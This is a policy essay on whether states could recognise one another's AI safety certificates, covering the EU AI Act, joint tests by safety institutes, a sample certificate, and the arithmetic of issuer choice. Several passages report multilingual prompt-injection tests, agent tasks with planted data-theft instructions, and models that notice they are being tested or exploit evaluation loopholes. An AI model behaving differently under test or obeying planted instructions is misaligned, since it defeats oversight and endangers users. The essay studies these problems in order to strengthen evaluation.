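The European Commission's *Article 39* allows bodies established under the law of a non-EU country to be authorised to act as notified bodies if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. They must also meet the AI Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure "an equivalent level of compliance".

Suppose the Singaporean tester wants to assess emotion-recognition systems for sale in Europe. The EU and Singapore must first conclude an agreement that covers these assessments. Without one, the tester cannot proceed, however good it is. With an agreement in place, the tester must show that it is good enough, which includes being independent of the companies it assesses and having enough qualified staff. It then needs authorisation, which Article 39 permits but does not guarantee. Once authorised, it would examine a system against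 the AI Act's requirements, and France or Poland would treat its certificate like one from a German body.

Recital 127 of the Act encourages such agreements and links them to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments on technical barriers to trade. It calls on the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements in particular. The recital is a little stricter than the article because it expects foreign bodies to meet the Act's requirements and omits the alternative of an equivalent level of compliance. A recital explains the law but cannot override it, so an agreement could probably use the article's more flexible wording. Negotiators would still have to settle what counts as equivalent.

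No mutual recognition agreement appears to cover the AI Act yet. The EU's agreement with Switzerland shows what one might look like. It covers 20 product sectors and lets companies sell a product from one market in the other without further administrative procedures, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's association, reports in *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) that the two sides signed an updated version on 2 March 2026, which was to take effect together with a wider package of agreements.

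Some products covered by such an agreement may well contain AI, but the agreement does not automatically extend to every law that applies to those products. In the similar agreement between Switzerland and the United Kingdom, for example, each chapter lists the laws it covers. If the EU's partners want their assessors to check the AI in a medical device as well as the device itself, the two sides will probably have to add the AI Act to the laws listed in their agreement.

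Article 39 also does not cover general-purpose models, because notified bodies do not certify them. Even with every available authorisation, the Singaporean tester could not issue a European certificate for the language model in the example.

### Accepting an assessment or accepting a rule

Under Article 39, the EU would accept a foreign body's assessment against the EU's own rules. Accepting the foreign rules as equivalent would be a much larger concession. Suppose Canada allows a model to break into at most five of forty practice networks, Singapore allows eight, and a model breaks into six. If Canada accepts Singapore's testing but not its limit, the Singaporean tester applies the Canadian limit and the model fails. If Canada accepts Singapore's limit as equivalent to its own, the model passes in Singapore and Canada must admit it.

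The first arrangement requires Canada to trust the tester's skill and honesty, while the second also requires it to trust Singapore's judgement about how much risk is tolerable. Austria's acceptance of Salma's permit is closer to the second, so the EU's route for AI assessors is more cautious than Schengen's treatment of residence permits.

But a country can use the first arrangement only if it has rules for the foreign assessor to apply. Many governments have not set a limit on AI systems' cyberattack ability and lack the experts to do so. They would have to accept a foreign rule, copy one or agree on a common one. The governments that would gain most from foreign expertise would therefore often have to accept the riskier kind of recognition.

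Equivalence can also be hard to establish, even between countries with similar laws. When the United Kingdom left the EU, Switzerland wanted to preserve recognition with both. *MRA Switzerland*, published by SECO, the state secretariat in the Swiss economics ministry, explains that 13 product areas in the Swiss agreement with the EU were left out of the one with the UK. This was partly because nobody had confirmed that EU and British technical rules were still equivalent, and partly because Switzerland had no conformity mark of its own. In nine of those areas, Switzerland applied unilateral measures for the time being, a form of one-way recognition.

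Equivalence also doesn't last once the rules change. The EU introduced a new law on medical devices in 2021 without updating its agreement with Switzerland, and Swiss device certificates lost their recognition. *EU-Switzerland*, a report for the pharmaceutical and device industry, explains that new medium- and high-risk Swiss devices then needed certification from a body inside the EU, like devices from any other outside country. Switzerland sent 46 per cent of its device exports to the EU, while the EU got only 10 per cent of its device imports from Switzerland, so the Swiss had far more to lose. Meanwhile, Switzerland stayed in Schengen, and its neighbours kept accepting its visas.

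The rules on medical devices had been fairly stable for decades, but the EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. An agreement that treated another country's AI rules as equivalent would need a quick way to decide, after each change, whether the rules were still equivalent. Otherwise recognition might end abruptly, or continue after one side had weakened its protection.

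### A study of 24 countries

Few countries seem ready for arrangements of either kind. Qiao and her co-leads assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The sample included the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Germany, India, Brazil, Singapore and Ethiopia. The researchers graded each country on 22 indicators by checking 130 specific facts, such as whether a law was in force or a regulator had acted. The five grades ran from S at the top to D, and the researchers counted S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

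Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, or seven at most, reached the top two grades on an indicator that combines mutual recognition of certification, dispute settlement and cross-border enforcement. Qiao and colleagues found that more than half had relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and sharing standards and test methods. Governments evidently found it easier to join discussions than to act on one another's findings.

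The figure does not show how many countries recognise foreign AI certificates. To get an A on the combined indicator, a country needs three things:

- joint investigations or similar cooperation with other countries on AI since 2024;
- a court ruling or official decision about a foreign AI provider since 2024;
- either a way to handle cross-border complaints or rules on market access for foreign AI services.

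A country that had fined a foreign chatbot company and helped a neighbour investigate another could get an A without recognising any certificates, even if it insisted on its own tests for every model. With no record of enforcement, a country would get a C at best, even if it accepted Singapore's AI certificates.

Recognition of certification affects only the top grade, S, which requires a country to meet all six of the indicator's conditions. One condition is that the country's accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement. Those arrangements cover many kinds of testing and certification, so signing one is little evidence that a country recognises foreign AI certificates. The number of countries that must accept a foreign AI safety certificate could therefore be far below seven, and may be zero.

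The grades depend on what governments publish. The researchers marked a fact as absent if they found no evidence of it in their listed sources, and they acknowledge that they may have missed an arrangement that exists. They counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy. They declined to rank the countries, which was sensible given how much the published evidence varied.

The World Internet Conference's *Global Legislative Development in AI Governance Experience and Prospects* (2026) names the conference itself as a useful platform for cooperation between countries, so readers should treat that suggestion with some caution. The study describes the conference as an international organisation founded in July 2022 with its headquarters in Beijing. Two of the study's three leaders work at Beijing institutions, Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the third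 is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Baidu, but also from the British Standards Institution and the French safety organisation SaferAI. The finding about certification is less open to doubts about who produced the study, because the grading criteria are public and readers can check how little they measure recognition.

### The case for recognition

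Orgalim (2025), which represents manufacturers in Europe's technology industries, called for an agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom that would let British bodies certify products for the EU market again, a right they lost after Brexit. It argues that the added capacity and competition would shorten waiting times and lower costs. Orgalim has an interest in the outcome because its members would save money, but its argument about capacity applies well to AI. If European bodies are still waiting for designation in 2027, qualified assessors elsewhere could help with the backlog.

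Competition is a more doubtful benefit. A manufacturer may choose a new assessor because it works faster or because it is less demanding. Under Article 39, all assessors would apply the same requirements, which limits how far they can differ. But many of the AI Act's requirements call for judgement, such as whether a system is accurate enough for its purpose, so a lenient assessor can still approve a system that a stricter one would reject.

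Recognition is also of little use while so few certificates exist. If Canada agreed tomorrow to accept every European certificate for a high-risk AI system, it might wait a year or more for the first one. Qiao and colleagues suggest that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising the results. That order seems better for tests of dangerous abilities, because testers are still working out what to measure. An agreement could come sooner for products with an established system of assessment, such as medical devices.

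### Where states might agree on it

The group with the most relevant expertise is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government testing bodies from several countries belong to it and have run joint tests, the first of them when it was still called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In February 2026 it published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. It could help states write a common test, but its members are mostly technical bodies that cannot commit their governments to admitting a product. They might design the recognition system and leave ministers to adopt it by treaty.

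China has promoted a different forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that this intergovernmental body outside the United Nations launched in July, with founding members including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Because governments created it by signing an agreement, it may be better placed than the International Network to adopt rules that bind its members. Its broad purposes include safe AI development, but when it launched it had no record of testing models or supervising certifiers.

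Some people around the new organisation do want to move from principles to documents. *Can China's Artificial Intelligence governance experience travel?*, an article from the Chinese state outlet China Economic Net reprinted by the Associated Press of Pakistan, reports on a forum held alongside the Shanghai conference where China launched the organisation. Speakers at the forum presented certification as one of four practical tools to come out of China's wide use of AI. John Higgins, who chairs the International AI Governance Association and contributed to the 24-country study, told the outlet that turning principles into such tools was difficult but possible, and that engineers were already doing this work in international standards bodies.

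If each forum built its own system, a developer might need one certificate for countries close to China and another for countries close to the United States. That would still be simpler than a separate test in every country. But a state that trades with both sides, such as Brazil or Indonesia, would have to decide whether to accept both certificates. If it did, a model that had failed one test could still enter its market by passing the other.

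On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the United Kingdom would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The proposed subjects include independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact might include both the United States and China, which are members of the G20, as is the EU. Singapore is not a member and could take part only as an invited guest. Even if the members agreed that every powerful model needs an independent check, each could still insist on choosing who carries it out.

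## What a certificate must identify, and whether two testers would agree

Before Canada accepts Singapore's certificate for the language model, it needs to know exactly what Singapore tested and whether Canadian testers would have reached the same result. Salma can only be in one city at a time, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, retrain it overnight, connect it to new tools, or offer it to Canadians from a server in Singapore.

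### Tying the certificate to one model

A standard program can turn the files that hold a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, into a short string of characters called a cryptographic fingerprint. Identical files always give the same string, and changing a single number gives a completely different one. If Canada has the files, it can easily check that they match the ones Singapore tested. One certificate can cover every copy of the model, because all copies have the same fingerprint.

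If the model stays on the developer's servers, Canada does not have the files. An inspector would have to compute the fingerprint there, and would also need some assurance that customers' questions go only to those files. Canada could instead put a fixed set of questions to the public service and compare the answers with those Singapore recorded, but it could not insist on identical answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that a model's answers vary even when the tester sets the randomness setting to zero, partly because of how servers group requests.

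A model can get a new fingerprint without changing in any way that matters. Companies often store weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the files but may change the answers very little or a good deal. According to the Network's guide, different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, so a tester should at least compare the versions.

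The more serious weakness is that a model can become more dangerous while its fingerprint stays the same. For example, a developer can let it run programs on the open internet without changing its weights. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that the risks depend on the whole system, including its filters, tools, memory and sources of information. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and a version with access to the accounts may pay out the wrong refund. The certificate therefore has to cover the system as well as the weights.

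The company that sells an AI system may not control the model inside it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's supplier may update it without notice, so the system may change after it has been certified. The paper proposes a registry of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The registry would keep each verified version so that oversight bodies could trace changes. States could keep a similar registry of certificates, and Canada could then check whether the version on sale was still the one Singapore had certified.

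Salma has to travel to Vienna before she can do anything there, but someone in Toronto can use a model that runs on servers in Singapore. Canada would do best to apply its rules to any service offered to people in Canada, wherever the servers are.

### A certificate for an invented model

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from July 2026, proposes that evaluators report at least the purpose of the test, the kind of use it applies to, the method, the exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the result, and any conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany evaluations. A certificate must also state the permitted uses, an expiry date and the changes that would void it.

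Suppose the model in the Singaporean example is called Heron 2.1. Its certificate might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Heron 2.1 | Later change that requires a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Version and fingerprint | Heron 2.1, with the fingerprint of its weights | Any further training |
| Provider | The developer's own servers, at full precision | Another provider or lower precision (a short comparison may be enough) |
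| Safeguards | A filter that blocks requests for attack software | Removing or loosening the filter |
| Tools and permissions | Web search; can run code only in a closed environment | Letting its code reach the internet, or giving it access to users' accounts |
| Permitted uses | Chat service for the public; no use in hospitals or power stations | Any use outside this description |
| Languages | English and French | Launch in another language |
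| Test and date | Cyberattack test with the filter on, 12 January 2027; broke into 3 of 40 practice networks, limit 5 | Discovery of a serious fault in the test |
| Issuer and interests | The Singaporean body, which the developer paid for the test | None, but the issuer must report new interests |
| Expiry | 11 January 2028 | Continued sale after this date |

The developer can add servers, copies and customers without a new test, as long as it keeps to the conditions in the table. It can also redesign the website or lower the price.

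Further training is different, even if the developer means no harm. Suppose a Canadian bank fine-tunes Heron, training it a little more on a small set of examples, so that it writes better letters. The bank now has a model that nobody has certified, and the extra training may have weakened Heron's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Repeating every test for every customer that does this would cost far too much. Canada and Singapore could agree on a shorter set of tests for fine-tuned versions, covering cyberattacks and refusals.

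Whether a change to the filter matters depends on how Singapore ran the original test. If the filter was on, the result of three networks describes Heron and the filter together, and it no longer holds if the developer removes the filter. If Heron had stayed under the limit with the filter off, the developer could loosen the filter without affecting that result. Under the Network's guide, evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and justify the choice. A recognising state would need that record to know which changes void the certificate.

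A certificate needs a language field because safeguards that work in one language can fail in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japanese testers tried "prompt injection", in which someone slips in instructions that try to make a model break its rules. It worked on one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. French testers found a smaller gap, with both models doing 8 to 10 percentage points worse in French than in English on the same kind of attack. A certificate based only on English tests would therefore be weaker evidence of safety in Quebec, where most people speak French, than in Ontario.

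### What happened when institutes tested together

An exact description of Heron shows Canada what Singapore tested, but Canada would still need to know how far to trust the result. The best evidence on this comes from three joint exercises by the Network's members. The models they used are now out of date, but the members wanted to improve their methods rather than rank the models, and the reasons their results differed are still relevant.

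In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that Singapore's initial result on school mathematics was 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 for the United Kingdom and 96.4 for the United States. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code and records, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from each reply and how long it let replies run. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

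The institutes could not correct the differences in their scores on a reading test that included unanswerable questions, because nobody had made a mistake. They had deliberately given the model different instructions to see how much this mattered. The American institute gave detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and recorded a score of 82.7. Singapore and the United Kingdom used basic instructions and recorded 77.5 and 73.3. With a pass mark of 80, only the American institute would have passed the model. In a test for a dangerous ability, where a high score counts against the model, the same pattern would make the institutes that put less work into their instructions more lenient.

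The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages, and the model did best in English. The next exercise was mainly about languages, and nine members, not including the United States, carried it out in the months before February 2025. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override the models' rules. Singapore ran the tests, a third model graded the replies, and each institute had people grade the replies in languages it knew.

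The automated grader and the human graders differed on more than 5 per cent of replies in six of the ten languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent). The most common disagreements were over replies that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help anyway. In one case, a user claimed to have a lock of a named man's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model explained what a DNA test needs and suggested getting legal advice. The automated grader accepted the reply because of the warning, but the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

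Human graders also disagreed with one another. Two models gave similar replies in English and French about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to act on. The law can also differ between countries. Vij and colleagues note that one prompt meant to get the models to infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. A Canadian grader had no reason to object to a model that reproduced it. Still, more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the replies rather than from the graders.

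The human grades may have been closer to the automated ones than they should have been. The Japanese team reported that the human graders could see which model had written a reply and what the automated grader had decided. It recommended hiding both from them in future.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the same nine members tested agents. In one part, led by Singapore, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. Depending on the language, one of the two automated graders disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually more lenient than people, but they were stricter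 in Mandarin.

Agents are harder to grade because they take many steps. When an agent started on a fraud and then stopped to ask a question, human graders tended to fail it for having started, while some automated graders passed it for not having finished. The Canadian team noticed that agents often completed harmful tasks in English but only partly completed them in Farsi, because they mishandled the translated tools. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable, which is a good reason to retest them even after an upgrade unrelated to safety.

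In the other part, led by the United Kingdom, testers gave two open models hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool did not significantly affect success, but the choice of puzzle set had a large effect. Of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same with 39, so a single attempt at each puzzle would have been a poor guide to what either model could do.

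The test environment also made the models look less capable than they were. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults such as missing files or broken connections in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave a file the wrong name, which directly caused four failures in ten attempts. In a test for dangerous abilities, such a fault could help a model get a certificate it should not have.

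These exercises show a lot about why results differ, but they did not measure how often two institutes would reach the same verdict on the same systems. Each part tested only one or two models, and much of the measured disagreement was between people and automated graders. To support recognition, Canada and Singapore would need to test the same large group of systems separately and compare their decisions.

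### What the July 2026 guide settles

The Network's guide addresses several of these problems. It advises testers to write down what they want to measure before they start, try each question several times, check automated graders against human graders on a sample of replies, and report error margins. They should also keep full records, including the model's version, provider and settings. If they adjust their instructions to get better results, they should do so on one set of questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the total, and take the final score from the rest. Otherwise, the instructions may work well only on the questions used to adjust them.

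The guide says testers comparing models should always use the same scoring rules and graders. It is more flexible about instructions to the model, because a tester trying to find the most a model can do may have to adapt them. This is sensible, but two institutes could both follow the guide and still get scores nine points apart, as the British and American institutes did on the reading test.

The guide is also limited to automated tests of what models can do, using existing sets of questions. It does not cover tests of safeguards, agents or a model's tendencies, or how to interpret results, and it sets no pass mark. Heron's certificate depends on whether its filter holds, how it uses tools and how many networks are too many, so the guide would help with only part of the work.

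The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists five questions that members had not settled by February 2026: whether to base tests on a theory of how an ability could lead to harm, what to do first with limited money and staff, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems. By July, institutes had published advice on several of these questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

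The Singapore AI Safety Institute thinks there is no universal pass mark, because so much depends on how people use a system. It suggests that evaluators list failures they will not tolerate at all, and otherwise compare a system with its earlier versions, with people or with similar products. This is practical advice for a company deciding whether to launch, but it would not be enough for Canada, because a system can be safer than its predecessor and still be too dangerous, and another country may choose a different comparison. The institute also says that results from different deployments are still hard to compare.

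A common pass mark would also need political agreement. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the American standards agency, calls the February consensus preliminary. It says the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, and will keep advocating for its own interests. Other members may well accept American measurement methods without wanting the United States to decide how much risk they should tolerate.

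### Good results in tests and bad behaviour in use

Two institutes could also agree and both be wrong about how a model behaves outside the test. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in the news summary *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The report also found that tests before release increasingly fail to reflect how systems behave afterwards.

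The Network's own exercise showed signs of this. An agent that agreed to create a false identity and apply for an American social security number described the task as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. The testers counted at least seven cases in English where an agent seemed to know it was in a simulated environment. Models that notice a test without mentioning it are harder to detect, and the Network's guide describes measuring this as an open research problem.

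A consular officer has a similar difficulty, since applicants behave well at interviews. But the officer can also look at an applicant's history, such as whether they left on time after earlier visits. A new model has no such history, which is a reason to make its first certificate valid for only a short time and to base renewal partly on records of actual use.

### A worked example with 100 systems

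Suppose issuers A and B test the same 100 AI systems without seeing each other's results. A passes 80 and B passes 75. This hypothetical example shows why a high rate of agreement can be misleading.

| | B passes | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A refuses | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Both issuers pass 70 systems and both refuse 15, so they agree on 85 out of 100. They would agree on about 65 even if each decided at random, with A passing 80 per cent of systems and B passing 75 per cent. Both would then pass about 60 systems (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60) and both would refuse about 5 (0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05).

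Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. The issuers agreed on 20 more systems than expected by chance (85 − 65). With perfect agreement, the difference would have been 35 (100 − 65). Kappa is the ratio of these, 20/35, or about 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If B's country recognises A's certificates, it should care most about the 25 systems that B would refuse. A passes 10 of these, so 40 per cent of them could enter on A's certificate if their developers applied to A. Kappa does not show this because it treats the 10 systems that only A passes in the same way as the 5 that only B passes, so a recognising state should ask for the whole table.

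The table does not show which issuer is right. A may have missed faults in the 10 systems, or B may have refused them for bad reasons. To find out, the two issuers would have to go through the cases together, as the three institutes did with their mathematics scores in 2024.

The language exercise produced a similar table from real data. For one model, people and the automated grader judged whether the same 400 replies in Japanese were acceptable. They agreed on 360 (90 per cent), which gives a kappa of about 0.62. But people rejected 81 replies, and the automated grader accepted 40 of them. A country relying on that grader alone would have accepted almost half of the replies its own reviewers would have rejected.

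### What equivalence would require

Canada and Singapore could call their tests equivalent if they had good evidence that the same system would usually get the same verdict from both. That would require the same test conditions as well as the same questions. The 2024 exercise suggests that they should agree on the length of replies, the software that reads the answers and how much effort testers put into their instructions. For agents, they would also need to use the same tools and check that each task can be completed.

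They would then have to retest the same systems blind. A coordinator would send each system to both countries without the other's result, and preferably without the developer's name. It could also send some systems twice to check whether each issuer's results are consistent. The sample should include plenty of systems close to the limit, because issuers can easily agree on the obviously safe or dangerous ones. Even 100 systems may be too few. In the worked example, the 40 per cent comes from only 25 refusals, and the true share could plausibly be from about 23 to 59 per cent. There are not hundreds of leading models to test, so the coordinator would probably have to create variants, for example by deliberately weakening a model's safeguards.

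Each issuer would also have to state its error margins. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, they could expect a score between 74 and 89. By the same method, Heron's result of 3 networks out of 40, or 7.5 per cent, is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 20 per cent. That range includes the limit of 5 out of 40, or 12.5 per cent, so Singapore cannot be confident that Heron is below it.

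A cautious rule would pass a model only if its whole range were under the limit. With 40 networks, only a model that broke into none would pass. With 200 networks and the same success rate, Heron's range would be about 5 to 12 per cent, and it would narrowly pass. If Canada applied the cautious rule and Singapore looked only at the raw score, they would disagree about Heron despite using the same test and limit. A common pass mark therefore needs a rule for handling uncertainty.

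A serious objection to identical tests is that every issuer would miss the same faults. If every country used an automated grader that accepts any harmful reply that begins with a warning, kappa could be a perfect 1 while every country passed the same dangerous systems. The puzzle with the wrong file name would have misled everyone who used it. Developers could also train their models to do well on a test that never changes, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid alignment could encourage this gaming.

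Canada and Singapore should probably share only part of the test. A common core with the same conditions and pass mark would let them measure how closely their results agree. They would keep many of the core questions secret and replace them regularly, since developers can train on anything public. Each country would also run tests it had designed itself and that the other had not seen. If Heron passed the common core in both countries but failed one of Canada's own tests, Singapore would have a reason to look for something it had missed.

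The separate tests would make recognition less complete, because Canada would again do some of its own checking. It could limit this work by testing a sample of certified systems after they enter the market, rather than every system beforehand. Some dangerous systems would then reach Canadian users before anyone in Canada had tested them, so Canada would still have to test for the abilities that could do the most damage before systems enter the market.

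## How free choice of issuer lowers protection to the weakest level

If Canada recognised certificates from Singapore alone, its officials could study that one issuer closely. In an area with several issuers, the developer chooses which one to use, and Canada has to accept the certificate. A simple calculation shows how much that choice can reduce protection.

### Three issuers and one unsafe model

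In a hypothetical example, a strict, a moderate and a lenient issuer have false-pass rates of 2, 5 and 20 per cent. The false-pass rate is the probability that an issuer approves an applicant it should have refused. The states agree on which models are unsafe, the issuers make mistakes independently, and a certificate from any of them is valid throughout the area. A developer applies with an unsafe model.

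If the developer picks an issuer at random, the model's chance of getting in is the average of the rates. For n issuers with rates p₁ to pₙ, this is:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = (2% + 5% + 20%) / 3 = 9%

A developer that knows which issuer is lenient will apply there. The chance is then 20 per cent, the highest of the issuers' rates.

After a refusal, the developer can try the next issuer. The model stays out only if all three refuse it, so its chance of getting in is:

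1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) = 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 25.5%

Suppose instead that no model may enter the area until every issuer has approved it. An unsafe model then gets in only if all three make a mistake:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ = 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0002, or 0.02%

People in the strict issuer's country lose the most from free choice. An unsafe model had a 2 per cent chance of reaching them when their own testers decided, and now it has a chance of up to 25.5 per cent. Their government can do little about this by improving its own tests. Halving its false-pass rate to 1 per cent would lower the figure for the area only to 24.8 per cent, while excluding the lenient issuer would lower it to 6.9 per cent.

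### A fourth issuer and two defences

Now suppose a careless issuer with a false-pass rate of 40 per cent joins. The states could respond by sharing a record of refusals and barring any refused model from applying elsewhere. They could also run a second check on certified models. Assume this check catches half of the unsafe ones and keeps them out permanently.

| Arrangement | Unsafe model gets in, three issuers | Unsafe model gets in, four issuers |
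|---|---|---|
| Developer picks one issuer at random | 9% | 16.75% |
| Developer picks the most lenient issuer | 20% | 40% |
| Developer tries every issuer until one approves | 25.5% | 55.3% |
| Every issuer must approve | 0.02% | 0.008% |
| Free choice with a binding refusal record | 20% | 40% |
| Repeated applications with a second check | 12.8% | 27.7% |
| Free choice with both defences | 10% | 20% |

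Adding the fourth issuer more than doubles a developer's chance of getting a certificate if it applies to every issuer. But if every issuer must approve, even a careless one adds a little protection.

The refusal record stops second attempts, but its effect is limited because a well-informed developer makes its first attempt at the most lenient issuer. A record that only warned other issuers would be even less effective. If each issuer halved its false-pass rate on seeing an earlier refusal, the 25.5 per cent would fall only to about 22.8 per cent. The second check is more effective because it also applies to models that pass at the first attempt.

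These figures assume that the developer applies once to each issuer. If it could make a small change to its model and return to the lenient issuer, with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each time, it would pass within five attempts about 67 per cent of the time. A refusal record therefore has to cover close variants of a model as well as the exact version that failed.

### When issuers make the same mistakes

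The figure of 0.02 per cent is far too optimistic because testers' mistakes are not independent. Issuers that share questions or graders also miss the same problems, and a model that can detect a test may deceive all of them.

Suppose that 1 per cent of unsafe models have a fault that none of the three issuers can detect, and that the issuers' other mistakes are independent. If the issuers still approve 2, 5 and 20 per cent of unsafe models, the chance that all three approve the same unsafe model is about 1 per cent, fifty times the earlier figure. In the worst case, the two weaker issuers approve every unsafe model that the strict one approves, so their checks add no protection and the chance is 2 per cent.

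Shared mistakes make much less difference under free choice. In the same example, a developer that tries every issuer succeeds about 24 per cent of the time instead of 25.5 per cent. If the mistakes overlap completely, the chance falls to 20 per cent, because every other issuer also refuses any model that the lenient issuer refuses. Requiring every issuer's approval is therefore still much safer than free choice, but by a factor nearer to 10 or 25 than to the more than 1,000 in the table.

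### What the economic theories assume

Economists call protection a "weakest-link" public good when everyone gets the level that the lowest contributor provides. If each household on a low island maintains its own stretch of the sea wall, for example, the water comes in at the lowest point. A "best-shot" good depends only on the highest contribution. The discovery of a vaccine is one example, because only one laboratory needs to succeed for everyone to benefit.

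Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. With a weakest-link good such as a shared flood wall, a household that neglects its stretch floods its own home, and its neighbours cannot make up for the neglect by building their stretches higher.

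AI certificates have the same structure, but the incentives to test well may be weaker. A state with a lenient issuer may gain fees and investment from developers while most of the harm happens abroad. Or it may want to test well but lack the staff. The island comparison is also slightly too favourable, because repeated applications can lower protection below the weakest issuer's level. When developers reapply, the area stops 74.5 per cent of unsafe models, although the lenient issuer stops 80 per cent of those it sees.

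Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, treat the applicant's choice of certifier as part of a three-stage game. The owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, the certifier gives an opinion and may demand changes, and users decide whether to adopt it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users or lets the owner charge more.

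Suppose a strict certifier approves half of all applicants and its certificate attracts 100 customers, while a lenient one approves nine in ten but its certificate attracts only 40. An applicant can expect 50 customers from applying to the strict certifier and 36 from the lenient one, so it chooses the strict one. If customers treat the two certificates alike and either attracts 100, the applicant can expect 90 customers from the lenient certifier and chooses that one instead.

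Mutual recognition pushes the market towards the second case, since every certificate gives the same legal access. Customers may also care little about the danger. A company that buys a language model wants it to be useful, and if the model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the harm falls on people who never bought it. Lerner and Tirole also found that owners of more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. The developer of a leading AI model would probably lose fewer customers over a lenient certificate than a little-known competitor would, because customers want the model anyway.

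A third line of work concerns the terms on which states accept each other's decisions. *Mutual Recognition on "Trial"* (Nicolaïdis and Schmidt, 2007) describes how European governments "managed" recognition of services from the 1980s. They first agreed on minimum standards, then limited which services or customers recognition covered, left some control with the receiving state, and monitored the results. Some insurance laws, for example, treated customers differently depending on whether they could cope with a foreign insurer's rules.

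Each of these conditions corresponds to part of the calculation. Minimum standards should lower the highest false-pass rate, and control by the receiving state acts as a second check. Limits on scope reduce the damage an unsafe model can do once it gets in. Monitoring helps states find out which issuer has the 20 per cent rate, since they may not know in advance.

Nicolaïdis and Schmidt also observe that standards do not seem to have fallen in the services where states had already adopted recognition. This counts against the idea that competition between issuers always drives standards down, but those services had the protections just described. Monitoring after the fact also suits insurance better than AI, because regulators can often stop a badly run insurer before most customers lose money, while a model can do serious damage on its first day.

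The assumption of informed choice fits AI companies better than it fits travellers. A tourist applies for a visa every year or two and knows the consulates mostly by rumour. The few companies that build leading models release new versions often, work with testers for weeks at a time and employ specialists in regulation, so they would soon learn which issuer asked the fewest questions. The 20 and 25.5 per cent figures are the realistic ones for these companies, and the 9 per cent figure would apply only if they could no longer choose their issuer.

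### The main-destination rule

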